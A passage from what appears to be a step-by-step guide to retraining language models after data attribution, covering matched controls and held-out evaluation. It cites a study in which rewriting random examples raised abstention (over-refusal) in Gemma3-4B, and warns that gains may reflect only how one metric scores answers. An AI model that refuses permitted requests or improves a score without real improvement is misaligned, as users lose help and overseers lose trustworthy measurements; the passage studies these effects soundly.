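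6. **Retrain with a matched control.** The control should make the same kind of change to the same number of random examples, with several training runs in each condition. Experiments support this step strongly. In Luo and colleagues' study, rewriting random examples alone raised abstention in Gemma3-4B by five points, which a team without a control would have credited to the attribution.

7. **Score the new models on metrics that played no part in the selection.** These should include the metric set aside in step 2, preferably with human ratings or a different judge. The fall on XSTest supports testing for side effects, and rejecting any change that exceeds the tolerances from step 4 is an inference. If the main metric improves but the reserved metric of the same construct does not, the team should examine the answers themselves before releasing the model, because the data it changed may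 have affected only how the first metric scores them.
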